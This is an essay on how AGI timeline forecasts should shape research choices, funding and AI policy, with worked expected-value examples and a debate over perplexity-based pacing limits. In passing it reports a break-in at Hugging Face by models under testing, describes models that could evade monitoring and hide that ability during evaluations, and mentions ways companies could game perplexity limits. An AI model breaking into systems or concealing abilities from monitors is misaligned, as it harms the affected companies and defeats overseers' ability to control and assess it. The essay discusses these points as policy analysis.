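Suppose a researcher has to choose between two projects. One takes a year, is worth 1 unit of benefit, and has a 95% chance of finishing before AGI. The other takes five years and is worth 2 units if it finishes in time and nothing if it doesn't. Their expected values are:

one-year project = 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

five-year project = 2 × chance that AGI takes more than five years

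The five-year project is better only if that chance is above 47.5%. The project is worth 1.10 at 55% and 0.80 at 40%, so a revision from 55% to 40% reverses the ranking.

Few model releases justify a revision of 15 points. By the rough estimate given earlier, a typical launch should move a forecast by about 3.5 points, which changes the value of the five-year project by only 0.07. A revision that small can reverse the ranking only when the two projects are almost equally good, and then the researcher loses little by ignoring it.

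The 47.5% threshold depends heavily on assuming that an unfinished project is worthless. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people could hand incomplete research to AI systems, which might finish in months work that would have taken humans decades. If the unfinished five-year project were worth 0.5, the threshold would drop to 30%, and the researcher should keep going even at 40%. This argument relies on people being able to direct AI researchers well and trust their results, which is one of the goals of safety research.

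The example also leaves out what the researcher does after the first year. Suppose an equally good one-year project is available every year, and the chance that AGI hasn't arrived falls steadily from 95% after one year to 55% after five. If each short project is worth 1 when finished before AGI, five in a row have an expected value of 3.75, and a five-year project has to be worth almost 7 to match them. Long projects therefore usually need a very large payoff. Ord thinks some have one, because organisations and research fields can keep growing for years after someone starts them.

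### The cost of changing course

A researcher who changes projects has to learn a new subject, and an organisation may have to hire different staff and abandon work it has begun. Suppose each change reduces the value of the work by 0.10. When the forecast drops to 40%, moving to the one-year project gains 0.15 before that loss, so the change looks worthwhile. If the forecast soon returns to 55%, moving back looks worthwhile for the same reason. But the two changes together lose 0.20, which leaves the researcher with 0.90. Staying with the five-year project throughout would have been worth 1.10, and choosing the one-year project at the start would have been worth 0.95.

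Both changes made sense if the forecast was not going to change again. A researcher who expects more news should sometimes wait for it. Suppose the forecast is 40%, and a report next month is equally likely to move it to 55% or 25%. Keeping the five-year project until then is worth 0.975 on average, compared with 0.875 for switching at once, because the researcher who waits bears the loss from switching only if the news favors it. A month's delay does little harm in this case, but it could be a serious loss to someone whose work has to produce results within six months.

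Shorter timelines led Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, to close an open call for proposals. One of its grantmakers explained in May 2026, in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, that as the staff's timelines shortened, they spent more time identifying missing organisations and recruiting people to found them, which takes far more staff time per dollar than assessing applications.

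### Who has changed plans

The clearest published change of strategy came from 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. In spring 2025 it decided to focus on AGI and do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), 80,000 Hours said it did this partly because AGI could plausibly come much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier.

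In its original 2025 announcement, 80,000 Hours called AGI plausible "by 2030". In early 2026 it changed this to "within the next decade", because it now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, but it kept its strategy. It had promised in the announcement to look for signs that the plan was failing, but it named no specific ones and set a fairly high bar for reversing. A reader called untanglerfish suggested that 80,000 Hours commit in advance to returning to its old focus if, for example, models failed to reach a stated benchmark score by 2030. A high bar prevents disruptive reversals, but without stated conditions outsiders can't easily tell whether an organisation is ignoring noise or evidence.

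Funders have changed their plans too, but only partly because of timelines. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, its commitments to technical AI safety, security and building the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and were on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026. The head of this grantmaking had come to expect transformative AI sooner, citing coding agents, AI companies' revenue and their own daily use of AI, among other things. Coefficient Giving also expects a wave of new donors and wants organisations to be ready to use the money. It is also increasing its grants for global health and farm animal welfare, which AGI timelines don't obviously explain.

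Other funders' budgets are growing at least as fast. The *AI safety funder bulletin* expects Longview Philanthropy to go from $60 million in 2025 to $350 million in 2026, and the OpenAI Foundation from nothing to $250 million. Some of this growth is probably because donors now have more money. Coefficient Giving's commitments also doubled in 2025, when most forecasters who revised their dates moved them later, so its total spending doesn't seem to follow short-term swings in forecasts. Timelines have a clearer effect on how it organises its staff. In 2025 it created a team to plan for transformative AI within a few years, while its other AI teams hedge across different dates.

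Kairos runs training programmes for people entering AI safety. When it started in 2024, it estimated that its most promising trainees would need one to three years to make a difference, and short timelines led it to consider redirecting much of its work. It now puts the figure at five to nine months and is expanding, with $50 million from Coefficient Giving. Kairos thinks the figure fell mainly because people feel more urgency, so some drop out of university or leave well-paid jobs to start sooner. If so, shorter timelines leave trainees less time to help but also lead them to help sooner. The estimate is Kairos's own and covers only its best participants.

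News about AI also seems to affect who enters the field. Applications to Kairos's largest research programme rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, and many applicants said Claude Mythos or the Hugging Face break-in had prompted their interest. Kairos found that many more of the applications were weak, but the number of strong ones had also risen.

The reaction to METR's study of Anthropic in November 2026 was much faster, though so far it consists mostly of calls for action. Five days after the study came out, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to 2027 and called for companies to pause or substantially slow frontier AI development. Lifland and colleagues argued that companies were not on track to align an AI that could replace their best researchers, and that China could probably steal the method for training it. They wanted all the companies to pause together and an international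 agreement to follow.

Three days later, Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, urged people without technical skills to work only on efforts that could bring about a pause or a sharp slowdown within 6 to 12 months. The options were persuading the companies, lobbying California and, if an incident much worse than the Hugging Face break-in occurred, lobbying the federal government. Jurkovic recommended that outside technical experts measure AI progress and investigate incidents, partly to lay the groundwork for a pause. Jurkovic also believed that most non-technical people in AI safety were not doing work likely to produce results that soon. If this one person's impression is right, most of them had not yet changed their plans.

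Others reportedly gave up on slower approaches such as policy. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that some people in AI safety had lost hope of a policy solution. They quote the journalist Kelsey Piper, who describes people in the San Francisco Bay Area who had largely given up on legislation and treaties. Piper considers this a terrible plan because their only remaining option is to persuade the companies to slow themselves down. Neither account gives names or numbers, so the evidence is anecdotal.

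None of these accounts describes an organisation that changed course and then changed back. Simple arithmetic can show how repeated reversals would do damage, but documented examples are hard to find. Organisations may be reluctant to publicise a reversal.

### Concentrating on early dates

Many people in AI safety think they should give early AGI dates more weight than probability alone would justify. If AGI comes soon, few others will have had time to help, so each person's work will matter more, and the danger will probably be greater. It is also easier to plan for a world that still resembles today's. If AGI turns out to be further away, people can take up slower work later.

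Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren’t Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note from January, disputes part of this. It separates the probability of a scenario from its leverage, meaning how much good a person could do if that scenario happened. For work to prevent AI from taking over, it measures leverage as:

reduction in the risk of takeover × value of the future if there is no takeover

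The note compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It estimates that a future without a takeover would be worth 30–50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because a sudden transition makes it more likely that a handful of people end up controlling most of the world's resources. Reducing the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as reducing it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

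The next step is to multiply each reduction by the probability of its scenario. Someone who thinks the 2035 scenario is twice as likely would need a reduction of 2.6 to 3 points in the 2027 scenario to justify focusing on 2027. If new evidence makes the scenarios equally likely, 1.3 to 1.5 points is enough again. Someone who could achieve 2 points should then switch to the 2027 scenario, while someone who could achieve 4 should already have been working on it.

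Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well have more leverage if AGI comes early. For funders, it favours the middle scenario, since money can't quickly produce trained researchers or good organisations. It also argues that some slow work can't wait, such as building up AI safety research in China. That will probably take many years, and China's attitude matters more the later AGI arrives. These conclusions depend on estimates of how good very different futures would be, and people could reasonably choose other numbers.

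### Spreading the work across dates

Ord thinks experts disagree too much for anyone to plan around a single date. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range runs from three to a hundred years away. He gave the same median when Wiblin interviewed him in August 2026. He recommends hedging by preparing for transformative AI to arrive early while also starting work that will help if it arrives late.

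One of Ord's examples is a book, which takes about five years to write, publish and have an effect. He gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within five years, so a new book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. In November, members of the AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance of AI that beats top experts before 2028. They would have to conclude that the book keeps at most 35–65% of its value, and probably much less. They could agree with Ord's way of making the decision and still advise against writing the book.

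The case for hedging is stronger for a whole field than for one person. In the earlier example, a researcher whose forecast moves from 55% to 40% should switch entirely to the one-year project if switching is easy. But if everyone did the same, they would soon run out of good short projects. Suppose each doubling of the people on one kind of work adds a fixed benefit, proportional to that work's expected value in the example. Then the best share of people on five-year projects falls from 54% to 46% when the forecast falls from 55% to 40%, so only about one person in twelve should switch.

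Nobody seems to know the actual split. Ord suspects that people working on AI safety have gone beyond hedging and are betting on early AI, while governments and the rest of society do too little to prepare for it. He admits he can't be sure, because it is hard to see everyone's work at once.

Safety organisations also have a financial reason to prepare for slower progress. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. Many donors hold much of their wealth in AI, so their money could disappear just as AGI came to look further off and slower work became more attractive. One commenter wondered whether this would matter, since funding might be worth less in such a world. That may be true of emergency work, but a ten-year research programme would still have to pay its staff.

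### Work that is useful on any date

People can avoid some of these choices by doing work that helps whenever AGI arrives. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments build expertise in evaluating AI systems, track trends in their capabilities and maintain forums for international coordination. In the earlier example, a two-year project worth 1.2 with an 85% chance of finishing in time would have an expected value of 1.02. That is 0.08 less than the five-year project when the forecast is 55%, and more than the one-year project when the forecast is 40%. A researcher who chose it could ignore swings between those two forecasts, because switching would gain at most 0.08, less than the switching cost of 0.10.

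A project that takes time to finish may be useful under one forecast and too late under another. Jurkovic thinks the median date for superintelligence may be early 2028, in which case a two-year project that began in November 2026 would probably finish too late. Sarma and colleagues consider the difference between AGI in 2027 and in 2030 "of limited operational consequence". That is reasonable for a government building institutions that should last for decades, but the difference could determine whether a three-year research project is worth starting.

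Never reacting to news can also lead to worse choices. Suppose the researcher on the five-year project learns something that justifies lowering the forecast from 55% to 20%. The project is now worth 0.40, while switching would yield 0.85 after subtracting the losses from the switch itself. Staying therefore loses 0.45, more than four unnecessary switches would lose. Cotra called METR's study the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years. Someone who had learned from GPT-5 to distrust excitement about AI, and ignored the study for that reason, would have missed much better evidence than most launches provide.

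Sarma and colleagues suggest deciding in advance what evidence should trigger a review of plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or substantially automating more than half of AI research. The second condition may not be far off, since Claude was already leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development by August 2026. However, leading work may not be the same as substantially automating it.

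## How do changing judgments affect the timing of policy?

Governments change course far more slowly than researchers, who can switch projects after a launch and switch back within months. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force 39 months later. ChatGPT appeared about halfway through, and lawmakers had to add duties for general-purpose models, which the original text did not address. At the 2026 pace of one major launch from OpenAI or Anthropic every 18 days, about 66 launches would occur between the proposal of a law that took as long and its entry into force.

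### Fast opinion and slow law

Two ideas from political science help explain what happens when opinion changes faster than law. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", in which the public becomes alarmed about a problem, realises how much a solution would cost, and loses interest, often before the problem is solved. Downs added that organisations founded during the alarm often outlast it. In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon argued that policy changes when a recognised problem, a worked-out proposal and favourable politics coincide. He called these moments "policy windows". They are brief, so people who already have a proposal ready tend to get it adopted.

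Slow procedures also reduce the effect of brief swings in opinion. Suppose a bill needs support at four stages, such as a committee, two chambers and a signature. If opinion favours it half the time, and the stages are far enough apart for opinion to change between them, it passes about 6% of the time, compared with 50% for a decision that needs one signature. Swings in opinion should therefore have the most influence on executive orders, export licences and voluntary agreements, which are also the easiest to undo. Repealing a law takes the same stages as passing one, so a law passed during a brief period of alarm may last for years.

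### GPT-5 and Washington

David Sacks's post of August 2025, two days after GPT-5 came out, is the best-known attempt to draw a policy lesson from a launch. His argument, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), was more about whether one company would dominate the technology than about whether progress had plateaued. Sacks wrote that "doomers" had expected the leading model to improve itself and pull ahead of the others. Instead, he argued, the top models had similar scores, kept overtaking one another and were becoming more specialised. He acknowledged strong improvement and, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), wrote that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

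Close competition in August 2025 was only weak evidence against the theory Sacks was attacking, because *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of this kind, didn't have AI automating its own development until 2027. *Yes AI continues to make rapid progress* quotes Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, who went further than Sacks and called the notion of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that was "now effectively proven wrong". Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* warned that policymakers would believe the story of a slowdown and see less need to prepare for transformative AI.

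Finding a decision that the launch caused is much harder. According to *Obsolete*, Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China shortly after Sacks's post. But in mid-July, more than three weeks before GPT-5 came out, Nvidia had announced that the government had promised it the licences. A deal giving the government 15% of the revenue from those sales came after the launch.

Obsolete also cites a think-tank researcher who told the Financial Times that the administration's efforts to help other countries adopt American AI probably reflected "a different belief in the likelihood of a hard AGI take-off". The researcher may well be right, but Trump ordered a programme to export American AI in July, before GPT-5's release, so the belief was not a reaction to that model either.

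Later decisions fit the mood even less well. In December 2025, two weeks after Claude Opus 4.5 came out, Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill in September 2024, less than three weeks after OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model. A year later, when journalists were asking whether AI progress had stalled, he signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans. SB 53 was milder than the bill he vetoed, which probably mattered more than views of the latest model.

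GPT-5's reception seems to have given officials a new argument for what they already wanted to do. It may still have had effects that left no record, such as discouraging someone from drafting a bill or calling a hearing.

### Europe's delay

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems, which cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The proposal allowed the start date to move from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It came three months after GPT-5's launch, and people reading the headlines that autumn might have taken it as a response to stalled AI progress.

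The Commission gave other reasons. Companies were supposed to follow technical standards to show that they complied, but the European standards bodies had missed their 2025 deadline for writing them. Several member states had also not yet appointed authorities to enforce the rules. The Commission's other main reason was competitiveness. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on the European economy had criticised the burden of EU technology rules, and in July 2025, a month before GPT-5's release, dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause.

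The Commission's choice of which duties to change is better evidence of its view of AI progress than the dates are. If it had thought frontier AI was stalling, it could have started by relaxing the duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Those duties had applied since 2 August 2025, and the proposal did not change their start date. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had also said in May 2025 that AI would approach human reasoning the following year.

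Judgments of progress may still have played a part, but in the opposite direction. Fear of falling behind in AI makes sense only if AI is advancing and valuable. An official who expects rapid progress may want stricter rules because the technology is dangerous, or looser ones because other countries are ahead. We therefore can't tell from a change in timelines which way policy will move.

### From the July letter to the White House accord

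The best evidence of a link between alarm and policy comes from June 2026, when Dario Amodei called for binding rules two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. Anthropic had supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, but Amodei now wrote that "the risks are clearly here" and proposed testing frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration tests aircraft. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes his complaint that policy, "and especially legislation", moves very slowly. He wanted Trump's executive order on AI to go further and require testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

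On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. A letter published on 4 September by the New York State Assembly (2026) asked the companies to immediately negotiate a pacing framework that outsiders could verify. The letter presented the framework as an addition to government action, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

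Amodei then published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

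The accord came 26 days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, but other causes are more likely. The employees' letter also came before the accord, as did the break-in at Hugging Face by models that OpenAI was testing. An incident like that probably worries officials more than a high score does. The companies' support also removed the usual opposition.

Kingdon's theory fits these events well. The break-in supplied the problem, and Amodei's essay supplied a proposal that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The accord called for similar steps just 17 days later, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It could come that quickly because it was voluntary. Auditors and safety teams may also be the kind of organisation that, as Downs observed, survives after public interest fades. If the companies do what they promised, these groups will still be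 in place after the next disappointing model.

### Amodei's proposals and Sacks's objection

On 30 November, Amodei proposed federal legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own development, and a controlled pace for frontier AI as a whole. He opposes a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) describes one speed limit, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next. Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to benefit itself.

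Sacks raised a different objection in September, asking why companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). They don't, and by November Anthropic and OpenAI had partly answered his objection. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Anthropic was delaying the pre-training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks and moving more than 100 additional engineers to safety work. It also reports that OpenAI had taken a similar step with its next flagship model.

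Six weeks is short, though, and METR had just estimated that Anthropic was progressing twice as fast as before. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted this pace with Amodei's appeals. The companies' best reply to Sacks is that a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival. Competitors who agree to hold back products also risk breaking antitrust law, which is a practical reason to want the government involved.

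The charge of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) treats the danger of a commercial race as real but notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggests that companies may want rules that keep out new competitors. Anthropic (2026) proposed testing duties for the most capable models, which would spare most start-ups but apply to a newcomer just as it caught up with Anthropic.

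Sacks opposed the advocates of stricter AI rules both after a disappointing launch in 2025 and during the alarm of 2026, giving different reasons each time. Anthropic supported regulation in both periods but asked for much more in 2026. If they are typical, swings in opinion change which arguments people find convincing more than which side they take. The companies' alarm had not persuaded Congress by early December. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) describes AI leaders in October as a growing political liability, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a "chilly reception" for Amodei's plan outside Anthropic.

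### Does an earlier date change what the public wants?

Advocates on both sides seem to assume that people will support more regulation if they think advanced AI is close. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested a related idea in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*. They gave American adults different forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive (2026, 2030 or 2060). Earlier dates made people somewhat more anxious about losing jobs to AI, but had little effect on their support for policies such as retraining workers or a basic income.

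The experiment concerned help for workers, so it can't show whether an earlier date would increase support for testing or restricting AI models. Reading a forecast is also less vivid than hearing that an AI has broken into a company's computers. Still, people told to expect transformative AI in 2026 wanted much the same from the government as people told to expect it in 2060. A typical launch might move a forecast by a few months, which would probably matter even less to them. If launches affect policy, they more likely do so through officials, advisers and companies than through the public.

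### Relaxing too soon and acting too fast

A weak launch can lead a government to stop preparing. Suppose a testing agency costs 1 unit to build and would prevent harm worth 10 units if a dangerous model appeared in the years after it opened. If officials put the chance of such a model at 40%, the agency's expected benefit is 4 units. A launch that lowers the chance by 3.5 points, the typical revision estimated earlier, reduces this to 3.65 units. Cancelling the agency makes sense only if the chance falls below 10%. If a government cancels it and changes its mind a year later, it has lost a year of preparation that extra spending may not recover.

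After a strong launch, a government may act before it understands what has changed. One example is the de facto ban on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which began three days after the model's release and ended by 1 July. Such a quick reversal suggests that the ban was poorly prepared, although officials may have learned something in those weeks that made it unnecessary.

Rules written in haste can also lock in a temporary understanding of AI. In October 2023, seven months after GPT-4 came out, President Biden ordered developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Capability and training compute had grown together until then, so the threshold was a reasonable guide to capability. Reasoning models weakened that connection. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so a threshold set between them would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed GPT-5, the more capable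 model.

Governments should therefore respond to news differently when preparing for AI than when restricting it. Hiring evaluators and writing emergency plans has little downside if AI progress turns out to be slow, so governments should keep doing both through a run of disappointing launches. Banning a model or delaying its training has much larger downsides and should depend on evidence about what models can do.

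### Rules that work in any mood

Deciding in advance which capabilities will trigger which duties can make policy less dependent on mood. Some AI companies already have such policies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes frameworks in which developers name capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make and use biological or chemical weapons. A developer can test for this by asking novices to simulate the key steps, some with the model and some without, and comparing how often each group succeeds. The debate over what counts as dangerous then happens before the launch, when nobody knows whom the answer will hurt.

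Amodei wants the government to block models that cross capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, and OpenAI's leaders made a similar proposal on the same day. But the effectiveness of such a rule would depend on the organisation that tests the models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, to evaluate models before release. CAISI couldn't block a launch, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

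OpenAI and Anthropic each launched a major model about every 36 days in 2026. If five companies kept up that pace, CAISI would receive a new model about every week. If each evaluation took four weeks, CAISI would need to run about four at once, all year. If the rule exempted minor updates, CAISI would have fewer evaluations to run, but somebody would have to decide which updates were minor.

Measurements can also be too imprecise to show whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so a duty that applied from 24 hours up might or might not have covered it. Legislators could apply the duty whenever the upper end of the interval crosses the threshold. Developers would then have a reason to pay for better tests, but the duty would also cover some harmless models.

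Reviews on fixed dates avoid some of these problems. The AI Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether the Act's lists of banned practices and high-risk uses need changing. A quarterly review in the United States would consider about five launches by OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so no single model would dominate it. But a danger may appear the day after a review, so a fixed schedule needs an exception for emergencies, and people will argue about what counts as an emergency.

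Governments could also pay for a standing forecast, in which the same panel answers the same question every quarter. If a typical launch warrants a revision of 3.5 points, the five launches in a typical quarter should together move the probability by about 8 points. A government could promise to reconsider its plans whenever the panel's forecast moved by 20 points or more. A change like the one in November 2026 would then trigger a review, but most launches would not. However, panel members can share a mistake, and they might adjust their answers if they knew that a large revision would have political effects. It is therefore better to use a forecast to start a review than to impose a duty.

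### The argument over perplexity

A dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 shows how hard it is to choose a measure even when both sides want one. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training. The model reads a passage and, before each token (a word or part of a word), assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its score depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

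log-perplexity = −average of log(probability given to the actual next token)

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If a model typically gives the right token a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10.

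OpenAI published log-perplexity scores for 13 of its models, tested on text from its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Perplexity itself fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of how OpenAI measured the scores, and OpenAI concedes that it tested the models on little data.

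The years when perplexity barely changes are a bigger problem for policy based on it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in perplexity, despite being almost three years apart. Over most of that period, OpenAI's best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 126 to 150. An official watching only perplexity would have concluded that AI had reached a plateau and seen no reason to act.

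In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, loss does not capture what models learn from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability scale, compared with o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Biden's threshold for training compute had the same flaw.

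Kaplan also thinks companies could easily make a model's perplexity look worse without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z and so assigns zero probability to every token containing it. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so one Z in the test makes the model's perplexity infinite, and a very capable model could comply with any limit. An auditor would notice that trick, but might disagree with the company about subtler ones, such as a change in how the model divides text into tokens.

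Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Larsen and colleagues worry that reinforcement learning alone may already be enough to turn current models into a superhuman AI researcher.

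Larsen and colleagues also expect a limit to create what they call an overhang. Researchers would keep finding better methods that their companies couldn't yet use, and progress could leap when the limit ended. If methods improve threefold each year, a six-month limit would leave a 1.7-fold improvement unused. They still support the proposal because they think a delay is worthwhile unless the harm from the later leap outweighs the benefit of the extra time, and because companies could amend a flawed standard once it existed.

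Kaplan wants to track three things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Together these would be much harder to game and are closer to what people fear, but they would also be harder for an outsider to check. A model that is good at evading monitoring may hide that ability during a test. METR could not publish most of its evidence about the speed-up at Anthropic, so a regulator would need the legal right to see such evidence before it could base a duty on the result.
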